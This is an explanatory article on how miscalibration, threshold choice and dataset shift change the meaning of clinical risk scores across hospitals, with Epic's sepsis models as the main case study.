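In the invented example, even the distorted scores are better than acting on nobody, which has a net benefit of 0, or on everybody, which also has a net benefit of 0 because the threshold probability equals the prevalence of 10%. If the action were more harmful, the threshold probability might be 20%, and each true positive would then be worth only four false alarms. If the scores were so overstated that the same 850 patients still reached the threshold, net benefit would be −0.094, and the hospital would do better to switch the tool off.

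Understated scores can reduce net benefit when the threshold is low, because too few patients reach it. If the threshold probability were 5% and only the same 50 patients reached it, net benefit would be 0.029, compared with 0.053 for acting on everyone.

Van Calster and Vickers (2015), in *Calibration of risk prediction models*, simulated 500,000 patients for each combination of prevalence (1%, 20% or 70%) and AUROC, calculated the correct risks, and distorted them without changing their order. Miscalibration reduced net benefit. A model that underestimated risk was sometimes worse than treating everyone when the threshold was below the prevalence, and one that overestimated risk was sometimes worse than treating nobody when the threshold was above it. Predictions that were too extreme could cause both problems. Predictions too close to the average were less useful than correct ones but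 never worse than having no model. Miscalibration reduced net benefit less when the model ranked patients well or when the threshold was close to the prevalence.

Van Calster and Vickers found the same pattern in real patients. After chemotherapy for testicular cancer that has spread, surgeons often remove lymph nodes that may still contain tumour. A model developed on 150 patients in Norway predicted whether the nodes held only benign tissue, in which case surgery brings no benefit. Among 315 patients in Indiana, the model discriminated reasonably well (AUROC 0.77), but its calibration slope was 0.53, so its predictions were far too extreme. It did worse than classifying everyone as positive at thresholds up to 15%, and worse than classifying nobody as positive between 65% and 90%. Recalibration removed both problems, although it was based on the same Indiana patients.

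The NICE Framingham model overestimated cardiovascular risk in British patients. At thresholds of around 20% and higher, well above the ten-year incidence of 6.6% in women and 8.7% in men, using the model to decide whom to treat was worse than treating nobody.

The harm from miscalibration depends on which thresholds it affects, as two prostate cancer models show. *Decision curve analysis: confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for net benefit* reports an AUROC of 0.67 for the Sunnybrook model and 0.61 for the PCPT model. The prevalence was 41%. Van Calster and Vickers report that Sunnybrook underestimated risk at thresholds below 41%, and at some of them using it was worse than biopsying every man. PCPT overestimated risk at thresholds above 41% and was harmful at some of those. Few men would want a risk above 41% before agreeing to a biopsy, so the PCPT error probably affects fewer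 decisions, even though PCPT ranks patients less well.

Newer models can have the same problem. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Machine Learning for Type 2 Diabetes Risk Prediction* (2026) tested a model built from one US health survey on data from another. People in the highest-risk tenth had a predicted risk above 50%, but only 40% to 45% of them had diabetes. The model's net benefit was positive at thresholds from 10% to about 18% and negative above that. At 18%, a tool becomes worse than no tool only when it produces more than about 4.6 false alarms for each true detection. The paper's explanation for the negative values, that the model produced more false alarms than true detections, is therefore insufficient.

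### Can a hospital just tune the threshold?

A hospital might object that calibration is irrelevant because it can choose the threshold using its own patients' outcomes. In the invented example, the overstated scores flag too many people at 10%, so the hospital would raise the threshold until only the 400 patients at highest risk were flagged. Net benefit would return to 0.044, even though every score was still too high.

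For a single alert, this is correct if patients with higher scores do have higher risks. Van Calster and Vickers cite a theoretical result that, under the same condition, a model is as useful as possible if its estimate is accurate at the threshold, no matter how wrong it is elsewhere. Epic's sepsis score can therefore be useful for alerts without being a probability.

To tune the threshold correctly, though, the hospital still has to find the score at which the real risk is 10%, which amounts to recalibrating the model at one point. *Optimizing for the decision not the prediction* (2026) uses a formal version of this idea as a comparison method. It fits the correction only to patients whose predictions lie near the threshold, then measures net benefit over a narrow band of thresholds around it.

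Expected calibration error is a poor guide to whether tuning the threshold will help. *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail* (2026) studied threshold tuning on 45 classification tasks and found practically no correlation between calibration error and the gain from tuning. The type of model with the largest average calibration error, 0.086, gained the least. The paper measured the gain with the F1 score, which ignores the relative harm of false positives and false negatives, so the result may not hold for net benefit. But it makes sense that an average over the whole range of scores would be a poor measure of the error at one threshold.

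Tuning the threshold fails if the model's errors prevent its scores from ranking patients by real risk. The earlier model gave a score of 20% to both younger patients, whose real risk was 10%, and older patients, whose real risk was 30%. If action is worthwhile at a real risk of 15% or more, the hospital should act only on the older group, but any single threshold on the score will flag both groups or neither.

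Adjusting the alert threshold doesn't fully correct for miscalibration if the doctor also reads the score. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing all the predictions of a prostate cancer model by ten. A hospital could restore its alert by dividing the threshold by ten as well, but a man with a 40% risk of high-grade cancer would still hear that his risk was 4% and might well decline a biopsy.

When several actions depend on one score, the hospital has to tune a threshold for each, and another for any new use it adds later. In the earlier example, the doctor needed to know which scores corresponded to real risks of 2% and 47%. Tuning a threshold for the first doesn't help set the second, and high scores are often so rare that the hospital would need years of data to tune a threshold in that range.

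Even for one action, there may be no single correct threshold, because patients' values differ. A man with school-age children may want a biopsy at a level of risk where an older man who dislikes invasive procedures would decline one. If the score is calibrated, each can compare the same figure with his own threshold. A tuned alert replaces their preferences with one average that neither can see. Van Calster and Vickers point out that the cautious patient is more likely to be harmed by a risk estimate that is too low, and the reluctant one by an estimate that is too high.

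### Moving the threshold when some error is likely

A hospital may expect a model to be miscalibrated but not know in which direction, perhaps because it has too few local outcomes to check. For this situation, Rothblum and Yona choose the threshold with the smallest maximum regret. Regret is the net benefit lost by using a given threshold instead of the one that would have been best in hindsight.

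Suppose action is worthwhile from a real risk of 5%, and any score could be wrong by up to 7 percentage points. A patient with a score of 3% could have a real risk anywhere from 0 to 10%. If the hospital acts and the real risk is 0, it has acted on a patient 5 points below the 5% threshold. If it does nothing and the real risk is 10%, it has missed a patient 5 points above that threshold. These mistakes are equally serious, so 3% is the best threshold on the score. At a score of 4%, the real risk could be as high as 11%, so the possible loss from doing nothing is larger than the possible loss from acting, and the hospital should act.

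When the correct threshold t is smaller than the largest expected error α, the rule is:

adjusted threshold = 2t − α

If this is negative, the adjusted threshold is 0 and the hospital acts on everyone. If t lies between α and 1 − α, the threshold does not change, because the real risk could be just as far below the score as above it. For example, with a threshold of 10% and a possible error of 7 points, the hospital should stay at 10%. Close to 100%, the rule raises the threshold instead of lowering it.

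Rothblum and Yona tested the idea on 2,159 patients with traumatic brain injury, 23% of whom died within six months. They trained a model without data on whether patients had hypoxia (a lack of oxygen) before or at admission. For patients with hypoxia, the model was poorly calibrated and, at some thresholds, worse than using no model. Adjusting the threshold to allow for an average error of 20 points almost eliminated this harm.

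This success is less impressive than it sounds, because at very low and very high thresholds the rule prevents harm mainly by ignoring the model. The version for average error is harsher than the formula above. With an error of 20 points, it leaves thresholds between 20% and 80% unchanged, but recommends acting on almost everyone when the correct threshold is below about 17% and on nobody when it is above about 83%. The rule can also be too cautious. When Rothblum and Yona had plenty of training data, allowing for a large error reduced net benefit. The method best suits a hospital that cannot yet measure the error. Once it can, correcting the scores is better than guarding against errors in both directions.

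### Good reasons for two hospitals to differ

Even with perfectly calibrated scores, two hospitals should use different thresholds if their values of H and B differ. A difference in prevalence alone does not justify different thresholds, because a calibrated probability already reflects prevalence.

The harm of a missed case or a false alarm can vary with the kind of patient. Rogers (2023), in *Optimizing the Implementation of Clinical Predictive Models to Minimize National Costs*, used Medicare claims from UC San Diego Health to estimate the extra cost of sepsis, which averaged about $24,000 per patient but reached $85,000 in some diagnostic categories. Rogers then simulated a separate threshold for each of 16 categories, assuming that a false alarm costs between 1/17 and 1/27 as much as a missed case. For an average patient, those ratios imply threshold probabilities of 5.6% and 3.6%.

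The principle is sound, but payments are a poor measure of harm to patients. In the category for infectious diseases, some patients with sepsis cost less than similar patients without it, and one explanation Rogers offers is that death shortened their stays. Choosing a threshold to minimise payments would mean counting those deaths as savings.

The right threshold depends on a hospital's capacity to follow up, because each alert uses staff time, a bed or a scan that another patient could have had. This harm to other patients is the same whether the flagged patient is sick or healthy, so it raises H and lowers B. Suppose H is 1 and B is 9 in a well-staffed hospital, and each follow-up in a busier one harms other patients by 1.5. The busier hospital then has an H of 2.5 and a B of 7.5, which raises its threshold from 10% to 25%. If it could follow up only 50 of the 1,000 patients in the worked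 example, it would be right to flag the same 50 who were flagged by mistake when the scores were understated.

The value of acting also depends on what would happen otherwise. If nurses on a ward check every patient each hour, they may find most sepsis cases soon after an alert would have fired. If those checks reduce B from 9 to 4, the threshold rises to 20%. On a ward with fewer checks, the alert may be the only early warning, so B is larger and the threshold should be lower.

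Two hospitals may use the same score for different decisions. Van Calster and colleagues explain that a cancer centre can use ADNEX to choose between conservative and advanced surgery for an ovarian tumour, while other hospitals can use it to decide whether to refer a woman to such a centre. For the surgical decision, clinicians from different countries considered thresholds from 5% to 40% reasonable. Clinicians who choose 5% accept 19 false positives for each true positive, compared with 1.5 for those who choose 40%. If a local hospital refers women from a 10% risk and the centre performs advanced surgery from 20%, a woman with a 15% risk should be referred to the centre and have conservative surgery there.

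## Why does the same score mean different things in different hospitals?

The cancer centre and the local hospital could agree that the woman's risk was 15% and still treat her differently. Often, though, two hospitals cannot rely on the same figure, because a score that is calibrated for one hospital's patients can be badly wrong for another's. The cause is called dataset shift, a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it now receives. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, describes it as a major cause of AI malfunction. The easiest kind to calculate is a change in prevalence.

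### Prevalence

Suppose a model's score of 50% is correct in a hospital where 10% of patients have the disease. Of 10,000 patients there, 1,000 are sick and 9,000 are not. If 90 patients in each group have the findings that produce that score, half of the patients who receive it are sick.

A second hospital also sees 10,000 patients, but only 2% of them, or 200, are sick. If the same findings occur at the same rates as at the first hospital, in 9% of sick patients and 1% of healthy ones, then 18 sick patients and 98 healthy ones have them. Each of these 116 patients still gets a score of 50%, but only 18 of them, or about 16%, have the disease.

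Odds give the same answer without patient counts:

1. At the first hospital, a prevalence of 10% means odds of 1/9, and a score of 50% means odds of 1. The patient's findings have therefore multiplied the odds by 9.
2. At the second hospital, a prevalence of 2% means odds of 1/49.
3. Multiplying by 9 gives odds of 9/49, which is a probability of 9/58, or about 16%.

For any score, the rule is:

new odds = old odds × (odds of disease in the new hospital / odds of disease in the old hospital)

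| Score, correct at 10% prevalence | Real risk at 2% prevalence | Real risk at 30% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 30% |
| 50% | 16% | 79% |
| 90% | 62% | 97% |

If treatment or other action is worthwhile once a patient's real risk reaches 10%, the hospital with 2% prevalence should act when the uncorrected score reaches about 38%. Neither AUROC nor the calibration slope reveals this difference, because the lower prevalence subtracts the same amount from every patient's log-odds.

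The calculation is valid only if sick patients have the same mix of findings at both hospitals, and healthy patients do too. If the second hospital sees the disease at an earlier stage, perhaps only 3% of its sick patients have the findings in the example. Then 6 sick patients and 98 healthy ones would have those findings, and the real risk would be 6% instead of 16%. Such differences are common enough that *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, a reporting guideline, warns that hospitals with very different prevalence may also differ in the kinds of patients they see.

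Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) isolated the effect of prevalence in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*. They trained models for 30 medical image tasks, then drew test sets in which the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. The images came from the same sources throughout, so the disease looked the same. Calibration error generally grew with the imbalance, and thresholds tuned on balanced data no longer gave the best decisions. Godau and colleagues also checked 53 papers that had used these datasets, and only one explicitly mentioned recalibration.

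Prevalence can vary with the season or with how researchers selected patients, as *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) notes. It can also differ between hospitals of the same type. *Prediction of significant prostate cancer in biopsy-naïve men* describes a model from Heidelberg, where 46% of the men in the training data had significant cancer. At University College London Hospitals, only 29% of the men did, and the model overestimated their risk. If prevalence were the only difference, a score that meant a 50% risk in Heidelberg would mean a 32% risk in London.

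### Patient mix

Hospitals with the same disease prevalence can still have different patients. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* explains that a model developed in a specialist hospital may give invalid risk estimates at a regional one, or even at a specialist hospital in another country. Discrimination also tends to be lower where patients are more alike, because the model has fewer differences to distinguish them by.

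The same score from Epic's second sepsis model can mean different things even within one hospital group. Dutta and colleagues tested how well its scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours and found an AUROC of 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Nearly all patients in intensive care are very ill, so abnormal vital signs are less useful for identifying who has sepsis. The threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity was 9 across all encounters but 18 for patients admitted from the emergency department.

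The findings that point to sepsis may change too. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance*, a study of a single hospital, found a statistically significant association with sepsis for 95.1% of the clinical variables in the emergency department, compared with 37.7% in intensive care. Significance also depends on the number of patients, so this comparison may exaggerate the difference. Lactate was the only variable with a consistent association in all nine services.

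Calibration often fails when a model moves to a new hospital. *Validation of 30-Day Pediatric Hospital Readmission Risk Prediction Models* tested three models at 47 other hospitals. One was adequately calibrated at only 3 of them, and the other two at 9 each. The models underestimated risk at some hospitals and overestimated it at others, so no single correction would have fixed all the errors.

The performance of the first version of Epic's sepsis model also varied between hospitals. *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction* (2023) examined more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals from January 2020 to June 2022. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several conditions and more cancer patients, according to *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, a summary from the University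 of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI). The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients. Version 2 works differently, but the same pattern appears there too.

Some models rank patients well at new sites. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of Duke University's sepsis model on 205,005 encounters from a community health system, with an AUROC between 0.906 and 0.960 at four sites. AUROC measures how well a model ranks patients, so these results don't show whether a given score meant the same risk at each site.

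### Scanners and laboratory timing

A model may score two women's mammograms differently because different machines took the images, even if the women's breasts are identical. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran a commercial tool on 22,673 mammograms from one Swiss screening programme. The median score, out of a maximum of 100, was 10 on Siemens machines, 8 on GE machines and 3 on Philips machines. Adjusting for age, breast density, family history and earlier surgery did not remove the difference.

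With a single threshold of 23, the tool flagged 23.5% of mammograms from Siemens machines but only 5.0% of those from Philips machines. It missed 12 of the 33 cancers that radiologists had found on Philips images, compared with 2 of 62 on Siemens images. With separate thresholds of 37 for Siemens, 30 for GE and 16 for Philips, the tool flagged 12.7% of all mammograms instead of 18.6%, and caught two more of the cancers that radiologists had found. But it still missed 8 of the 33 on Philips images, so the scores differed between manufacturers by more than scale.

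The maker told Blum and colleagues that most of its training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, which could explain the poor results on Philips machines. The exact thresholds are uncertain because there were only 130 cancers, and the researchers chose the thresholds with the Youden index and tested them on the same women.

A threshold can fail even when AUROC is stable. In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (2023), Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues set a threshold on images from one make of mammography machine so that sensitivity and specificity were equal. On another make, the model still ranked images well, but the sum of sensitivity and specificity was only 1.30. Realigning the scores with those from the first machine raised the sum to 1.65. In a simulation, a software update that sharpened the images was enough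 to make sensitivity and specificity unequal. Several of the researchers worked for a company that develops such tools. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when Google's mammography system ran live at 12 British sites, its scores had shifted enough to require new thresholds.

The timing of laboratory tests has a similar effect in models that use patient records. Epic advises hospitals to disregard its sepsis model's scores in the first hour if the patient has no complete blood count yet, because those early scores vary too much. Hospitals differ in how quickly they take and process blood. In the study by Wong and colleagues, 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory began in that first hour with no blood count, compared with 30.1% at Michigan. Those patients had no reliable score before their sepsis began.

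### The definition of the disease

A score is calibrated against a definition of the disease, and hospitals may use different definitions. Dutta and colleagues applied three definitions of sepsis: Sepsis-3, which is common in research; SEP-1, the basis for US hospital quality reporting; and the Adult Sepsis Event, which is used for public health surveillance. The Adult Sepsis Event requires sustained antibiotic treatment, so a patient whose doctors soon stop antibiotics may have had sepsis under Sepsis-3 but not under this definition.

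Two hospitals could reach different conclusions about identical scores from Epic's second sepsis model if they check it against different definitions of sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.94 for SEP-1, 0.89 for Sepsis-3 and 0.85 for the Adult Sepsis Event. Calibration was best for Sepsis-3, the definition used to train the model, but the expected calibration error of 0.05 was still large given that only 2.9% of encounters involved sepsis.

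Epic trained the first version of its sepsis prediction model on cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis. Karandeep Singh, who helped evaluate the model, objects in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that billing practices differ across services and hospitals. A model trained on billed cases partly learns to predict which cases will be billed as sepsis.

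Local practice can also determine whether a patient counts as having the outcome. *Clinical Phenotypes of Oral and Maxillofacial Space Infection* tested models that predict complications of serious infections around the mouth and jaw. The outcome occurred in 12.2% of patients at the original hospital and 43.1% at another, where the models predicted only about a quarter of the cases. The first hospital admitted 4.5% of patients to intensive care and the second admitted 37.3%, but their rates of tracheostomy, a surgical opening in the windpipe, were similar. The second hospital may admit patients to intensive care more readily. However, its group had only 51 patients, and the researchers could not separate this explanation from differences in the patients and their records.

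### Changes over time

A hospital can also change over time, and the first wave of COVID-19 was an extreme case. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts from the first version of Epic's sepsis model, using a threshold of 6 and at most one alert per patient per day. From three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case to three weeks after it, the number of patients in hospital fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634. Daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, so the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

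Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, which removed many low-risk patients. But even if none of the missing patients would have caused an alert, their absence would have raised the share of patients with alerts only to 14%. The rest of the rise must have come from higher scores among the patients who were there. They may have been at higher risk of sepsis, or the model may have mistaken signs of COVID-19 for it. The study did not measure the model's accuracy, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Singh says nurses at Michigan found the number of alerts untenable, and the hospital paused the alerts in April 2020.

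In more ordinary times, a model can be stable for months. Dutta and colleagues found no decline in the second version's discrimination between March and August 2024, but they did not report a weekly calibration check.

### Treatment prompted by the alert

A score can look wrong because doctors acted on it and prevented the event it predicted. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that predicts low blood pressure in ward patients with sepsis. Doctors see a high score and give fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure stays up.

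If a model correctly predicts a 40% risk for each of 100 patients, a hospital that runs it without showing clinicians the alerts will see 40 events. If prompt treatment halves that risk, a hospital that responds to every alert will see 20 and may conclude that the scores are twice as high as they should be. If it then lowers the scores, future patients with the same risk may no longer reach the alert threshold and will miss the treatment they need. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* points out that this distortion grows as the alerts prevent more events.

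If doctors withhold an effective treatment from patients predicted to do badly, those patients will do badly and the predictions will look correct. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can cause harm after deployment while keeping its discrimination, and that a decline in discrimination may be a sign of benefit. A hospital therefore needs to know how doctors responded to a score before it can interpret the outcomes.

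### One sepsis model in four health systems

The 2026 validation of Epic's second sepsis model shows how large the combined effect of these differences can be. Wong and colleagues used scores from live operation at four health systems: one large academic hospital each at Michigan and Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU), six academic and community hospitals at Emory, and one MetroHealth safety-net hospital, which serves many patients with little or no insurance.

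| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Sepsis prevalence | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that caught 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that score | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 38.9% | 44.2% | 71.5% | 60.3% |

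The researchers calculated the scores of 14, 29, 37 and 35 afterwards to give equal sensitivity at each hospital; the hospitals had not chosen them as thresholds. The scores differ even though every site had tuned the model, so any common threshold would work differently across the four. A threshold of 25, for example, would catch fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan and more than 60% at the other three.

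Michigan and Emory had similar rates of sepsis but needed scores of 14 and 37, so prevalence does not explain the difference in scores. Prevalence helps explain why PPV varied between hospitals. MetroHealth had the best specificity but a lower PPV than OHSU because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. If sepsis had been as common at MetroHealth as at OHSU, and MetroHealth's sensitivity and specificity had stayed the same, its PPV would have been about 50%.

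The threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases could range from 14 to 37 even if calibration were the same at every hospital. Where sepsis is hard to recognise, even correct probabilities will be low for many patients who have it, so a hospital would need a lower threshold. But the PPVs confirm that a score is not a percentage risk. If it were, at least 35% of the MetroHealth patients who scored 35 or more should have had sepsis, and only 20% did.

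Wong and colleagues offer three explanations for the variation. First, the model is probably better at detecting sepsis that begins before a patient reaches hospital, and it did best where more cases began in the emergency department. Second, it did worse at the two sites made up only of specialist academic hospitals, where patients were more complex and stayed longer. Third, the missing early blood counts may have affected some sites more than others. The first two explanations fit the nine-hospital study of version 1, but the four sites differ in too many ways to tell how much each factor contributed.

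Version 2 was better than version 1 at every site. On the same patients, version 1 had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and PPVs of 7% to 14%. Version 2 also did nearly as well when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or cultures. Even so, staff would have had to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours.

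The study identified sepsis from records using Sepsis-3, which requires a culture and antibiotics, so it missed any patient with sepsis who never received them. The alerts were live and may have prompted doctors to order cultures and antibiotics, which would make the model look more accurate. Wong and colleagues consider a large effect unlikely because sepsis rates stayed close to past levels and all four sites had already been using alerts from version 1. They did not separate emergency, ward and intensive care patients or measure whether the alerts improved outcomes. Because every site had tuned the model, the study cannot show how much more the scores would have varied without tuning.

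### Calibrated overall, wrong for a group

The same score can mean different things in two hospitals because their mix of patients differs, even if the model and the risk within each patient group are the same. In the earlier example, a score of 20% meant a real risk of 10% for younger patients and 30% for older ones, and it looked calibrated only because the groups were the same size. That score corresponds to a real risk of 26% in a hospital where 80% of these patients are older, and 14% where 80% are younger.

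In *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022) used data from 2014 and 2015 to test whether models that predict death in US intensive care units stay calibrated at other hospitals. Models trained at one hospital and tested at another had a median calibration slope of 0.853, where 1 is ideal, so their predictions were usually too extreme. When models were trained on several hospitals in one region and tested in another region, the median was 0.968.

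The overall slope improved, but this did not remove the differences between racial groups. Singh and colleagues compared African American, Hispanic and Asian patients with all others. The slopes of the two groups differed by a median of 0.104 with regional training, down from 0.159 with single-hospital training. The share of patients who died without being flagged by the models also differed between the groups, by a median of 4 percentage points. Neither group was always worse off.

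Chance probably accounts for part of these gaps. Singh and colleagues ignored the sign of each difference, so random variation could only increase the median, and one hospital had only 74 stays by patients in the smaller group. The result is good evidence that a model can be calibrated overall and still have errors in a subgroup, but weaker evidence about the size of those errors.

Income can matter in the same way. *Prediction without intervention* cites work showing that the Framingham heart risk score underestimated risk for adults of low socioeconomic status. Adding socioeconomic status to the model corrected this and moved 15% of those adults to a higher treatment category, but it did not change how well the model ranked patients by risk (its discrimination).

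The fairness audit in the four-system sepsis study could have missed errors of this kind. Wong and colleagues compared AUROC by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found no major differences beyond those that tracked each group's sepsis rate. But AUROC measures only how well the scores rank patients within each group, so a score of 30 could still mean a different risk for a younger patient than for an older one.

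## How do hospitals set thresholds, and why do their choices differ?

A hospital has to pick a threshold before it can switch on an alert, even if it does not know what a score of 30 means for its own patients. Some hospitals keep the vendor's suggested value. Others choose a threshold that catches a fixed share of cases, or one that keeps the number of alerts manageable. These rules can lead to very different thresholds for the same patients.

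### Who decides

For Epic's sepsis models, "each organization chooses the threshold score that determines when alerts appear," a company spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review in 2023. Epic recommends starting values. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic also says each health system must set thresholds by type of user, so a nurse's alert could fire at a different score from a doctor's.

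Several groups within a hospital tend to share responsibility for predictive models. In the American Hospital Association's 2024 survey, hospitals using these models reported who was accountable for evaluating them, and ONC, the US government's health IT office, published the answers in a data brief. Of these hospitals, 66% named a committee or task force for predictive AI, 60% division or department leaders, 55% a senior executive and 41% IT staff. About three-quarters named more than one group. The survey had no question about who chooses a model's threshold, which is a separate job from evaluating the model.

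### Rules that give different thresholds

In this invented example, a hospital assesses 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have sepsis, and is considering four thresholds. The net benefit in the last column assumes that acting is worthwhile once a patient's risk reaches 10%, so nine false alarms cancel out the benefit of one true alarm.

| Threshold | Flagged, with sepsis | Flagged, without sepsis | Total flagged | Net benefit |
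|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 380 | 425 | 0.003 |
| 20 | 40 | 200 | 240 | 0.018 |
| 30 | 30 | 90 | 120 | 0.020 |
| 40 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 0.017 |

If the vendor recommends a threshold of 20, a hospital that follows it will flag 240 patients. The Youden index, which several studies in earlier sections used, is also highest at 20 here.

A hospital that must catch 90% of sepsis cases needs a threshold of 10. Compared with a threshold of 20, this finds five more patients with sepsis and adds 180 false alarms, or 36 for each extra case. Wong and colleagues also used a sensitivity target, 60%, to compare sites in their four-system validation.

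If staff can follow up only 50 patients, the hospital will choose 40. That is sensible when the limit is real. It is harder to defend when the limit is just the number of alerts staff will tolerate, because nobody has then weighed the 30 missed cases against the work of finding them.

A threshold of 30 best balances harms and benefits. Lowering it to 20 would find ten more cases but add 11 false alarms for each, more than the nine the hospital is willing to accept. Raising it to 40 would miss ten more cases and avoid only six false alarms for each.

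This last rule is the only one that explicitly weighs missed cases against false alarms, but published examples from live alerts are hard to find. Rogers's cost-based thresholds for UC San Diego Health came from a simulation.

### Thresholds in published studies

There appears to be no systematic count of the thresholds that hospitals use. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, listing thresholds from a review of 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools. The studies used thresholds of 5, 6 and 8 for Epic's first sepsis model, and 14 and 21 for readmission. For the Deterioration Index, which predicts death or an unplanned move to intensive care, they used 41, 54, 60 and 69. Researchers may have chosen some of these thresholds without their ever triggering a live alert, and 22 studies cannot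 represent the hundreds of hospitals that run Epic's models.

The review's figures for the End-of-Life Care Index, a score for the risk of death, are a good illustration of what a threshold does in different groups:

| Patients | Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults aged 65 or older, south-eastern US | 15 | 57% | 88% | 12% |
| The same adults | 45 | 23% | 98% | 22% |
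| Adults with metastatic cancer, Stanford | 45 | 63% | 70% | 38% |

Among the older adults, raising the threshold from 15 to 45 nearly doubled the PPV but missed more than half of the cases the lower threshold had caught. Applying the threshold of 45 to the cancer patients instead had an even larger effect. The outcome occurred in 2.7% of the older adults and 23.2% of the cancer patients, so a threshold of 45 would flag fewer than 3% of the older adults and about 38% of the cancer patients. A clinic that wants to offer each flagged patient a long conversation about their wishes could manage that for the older adults but perhaps not for the cancer patients.

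### Michigan's threshold of 6

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known test of a hospital's own sepsis threshold. It covered the first version of Epic's model in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%. The study used the hospital's alert threshold, a score of 6, which was within the range that Epic suggested. Alerts were live on two units.

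At that threshold, Fierce Healthcare reports a sensitivity of 33%, a specificity of 83%, a PPV of 12% and an NPV of 95%. About 66 of every 1,000 stays involved sepsis. The model flagged 22 of those, missed 44, and also flagged 159 stays without sepsis.

About 12% of flagged stays and 5% of unflagged stays involved sepsis. By Hoessly's two checks, alerting at a threshold of 6 was therefore better than acting on every patient or on none only if the lowest risk that justified acting fell in the narrow range between 5% and 12%. At the three Boston hospitals that tested version 2, the range was 1.5% to 14%.

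A different threshold would not have solved the problem, because the model ranked patients poorly. Its AUROC was only 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documentation. A lower threshold would have caught more of the 44 missed cases, but only by adding many false alarms. According to a Michigan researcher quoted by University of Michigan IHPI, Epic's analysis defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which may explain part of the gap in AUROC.

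The same threshold of 6 produced far fewer alerts at two county emergency departments, which used it on Epic's recommendation. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, found alerts in 4.9% of 145,885 encounters there. At Michigan, the figure was about 18% of stays. Emergency visits are often short and many are for minor problems, whereas a patient who spends a week on a ward is scored hundreds of times, and any of those scores could reach 6.

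### Too low in 2021, too high in 2023

Epic responded to the Michigan study by blaming the choice of threshold. A spokesperson told TechTarget that the researchers had picked a value that "casts a wide net" and so produced more false positives. The spokesperson also said that the researchers had left out the fine-tuning needed before a hospital deploys the model, and that in real time the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. The researchers had cited the same group, 7% of the sepsis cases, as evidence that the model added little.

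Two years later, Epic made the opposite complaint about another study. TechTarget's *Epic Sepsis Prediction Model Lacks Clinical Decision Support Timeliness* describes a study that compared the first model with three simple scores that staff can calculate from vital signs and laboratory results. Epic's model was more accurate at high thresholds, but it missed more cases and its alerts came later. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that the study had used a threshold several points higher than most of its customers use, and that a lower one would give earlier alerts.

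Both replies are correct about the direction of the effect, since a higher threshold reduces false alarms and a lower one gives earlier warnings. But each change makes the other problem worse, so the two replies together do not show that any threshold would have given both few false alarms and timely warnings. The 2021 reply is weaker still because Michigan's threshold was within Epic's own suggested range.

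In its 2023 reply, Epic said that a threshold was higher than most organisations use. To say that, Epic must have some idea of what thresholds they use, so it may already hold the count that is missing from the research literature.

### How the counting method changes the verdict

A committee reviewing a threshold needs someone to decide what counts as a false alarm. Tuttle and colleagues tested version 2 in Boston at Epic's suggested starting score of 25. PPV was 14.5% when measured per hospital stay but about 4% when measured per prediction, and they think the lower figure would probably mean an unsustainable number of false alarms. The AUROC was also lower per prediction, at 0.62 compared with 0.86 per stay.

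They give several reasons why counting by stay makes the model look more accurate than it is. For patients with sepsis, the results omit any false alarms more than eight hours before onset. Stays without sepsis were usually short, with a median of 4.7 hours compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis, so the score had few chances to produce a false alarm.

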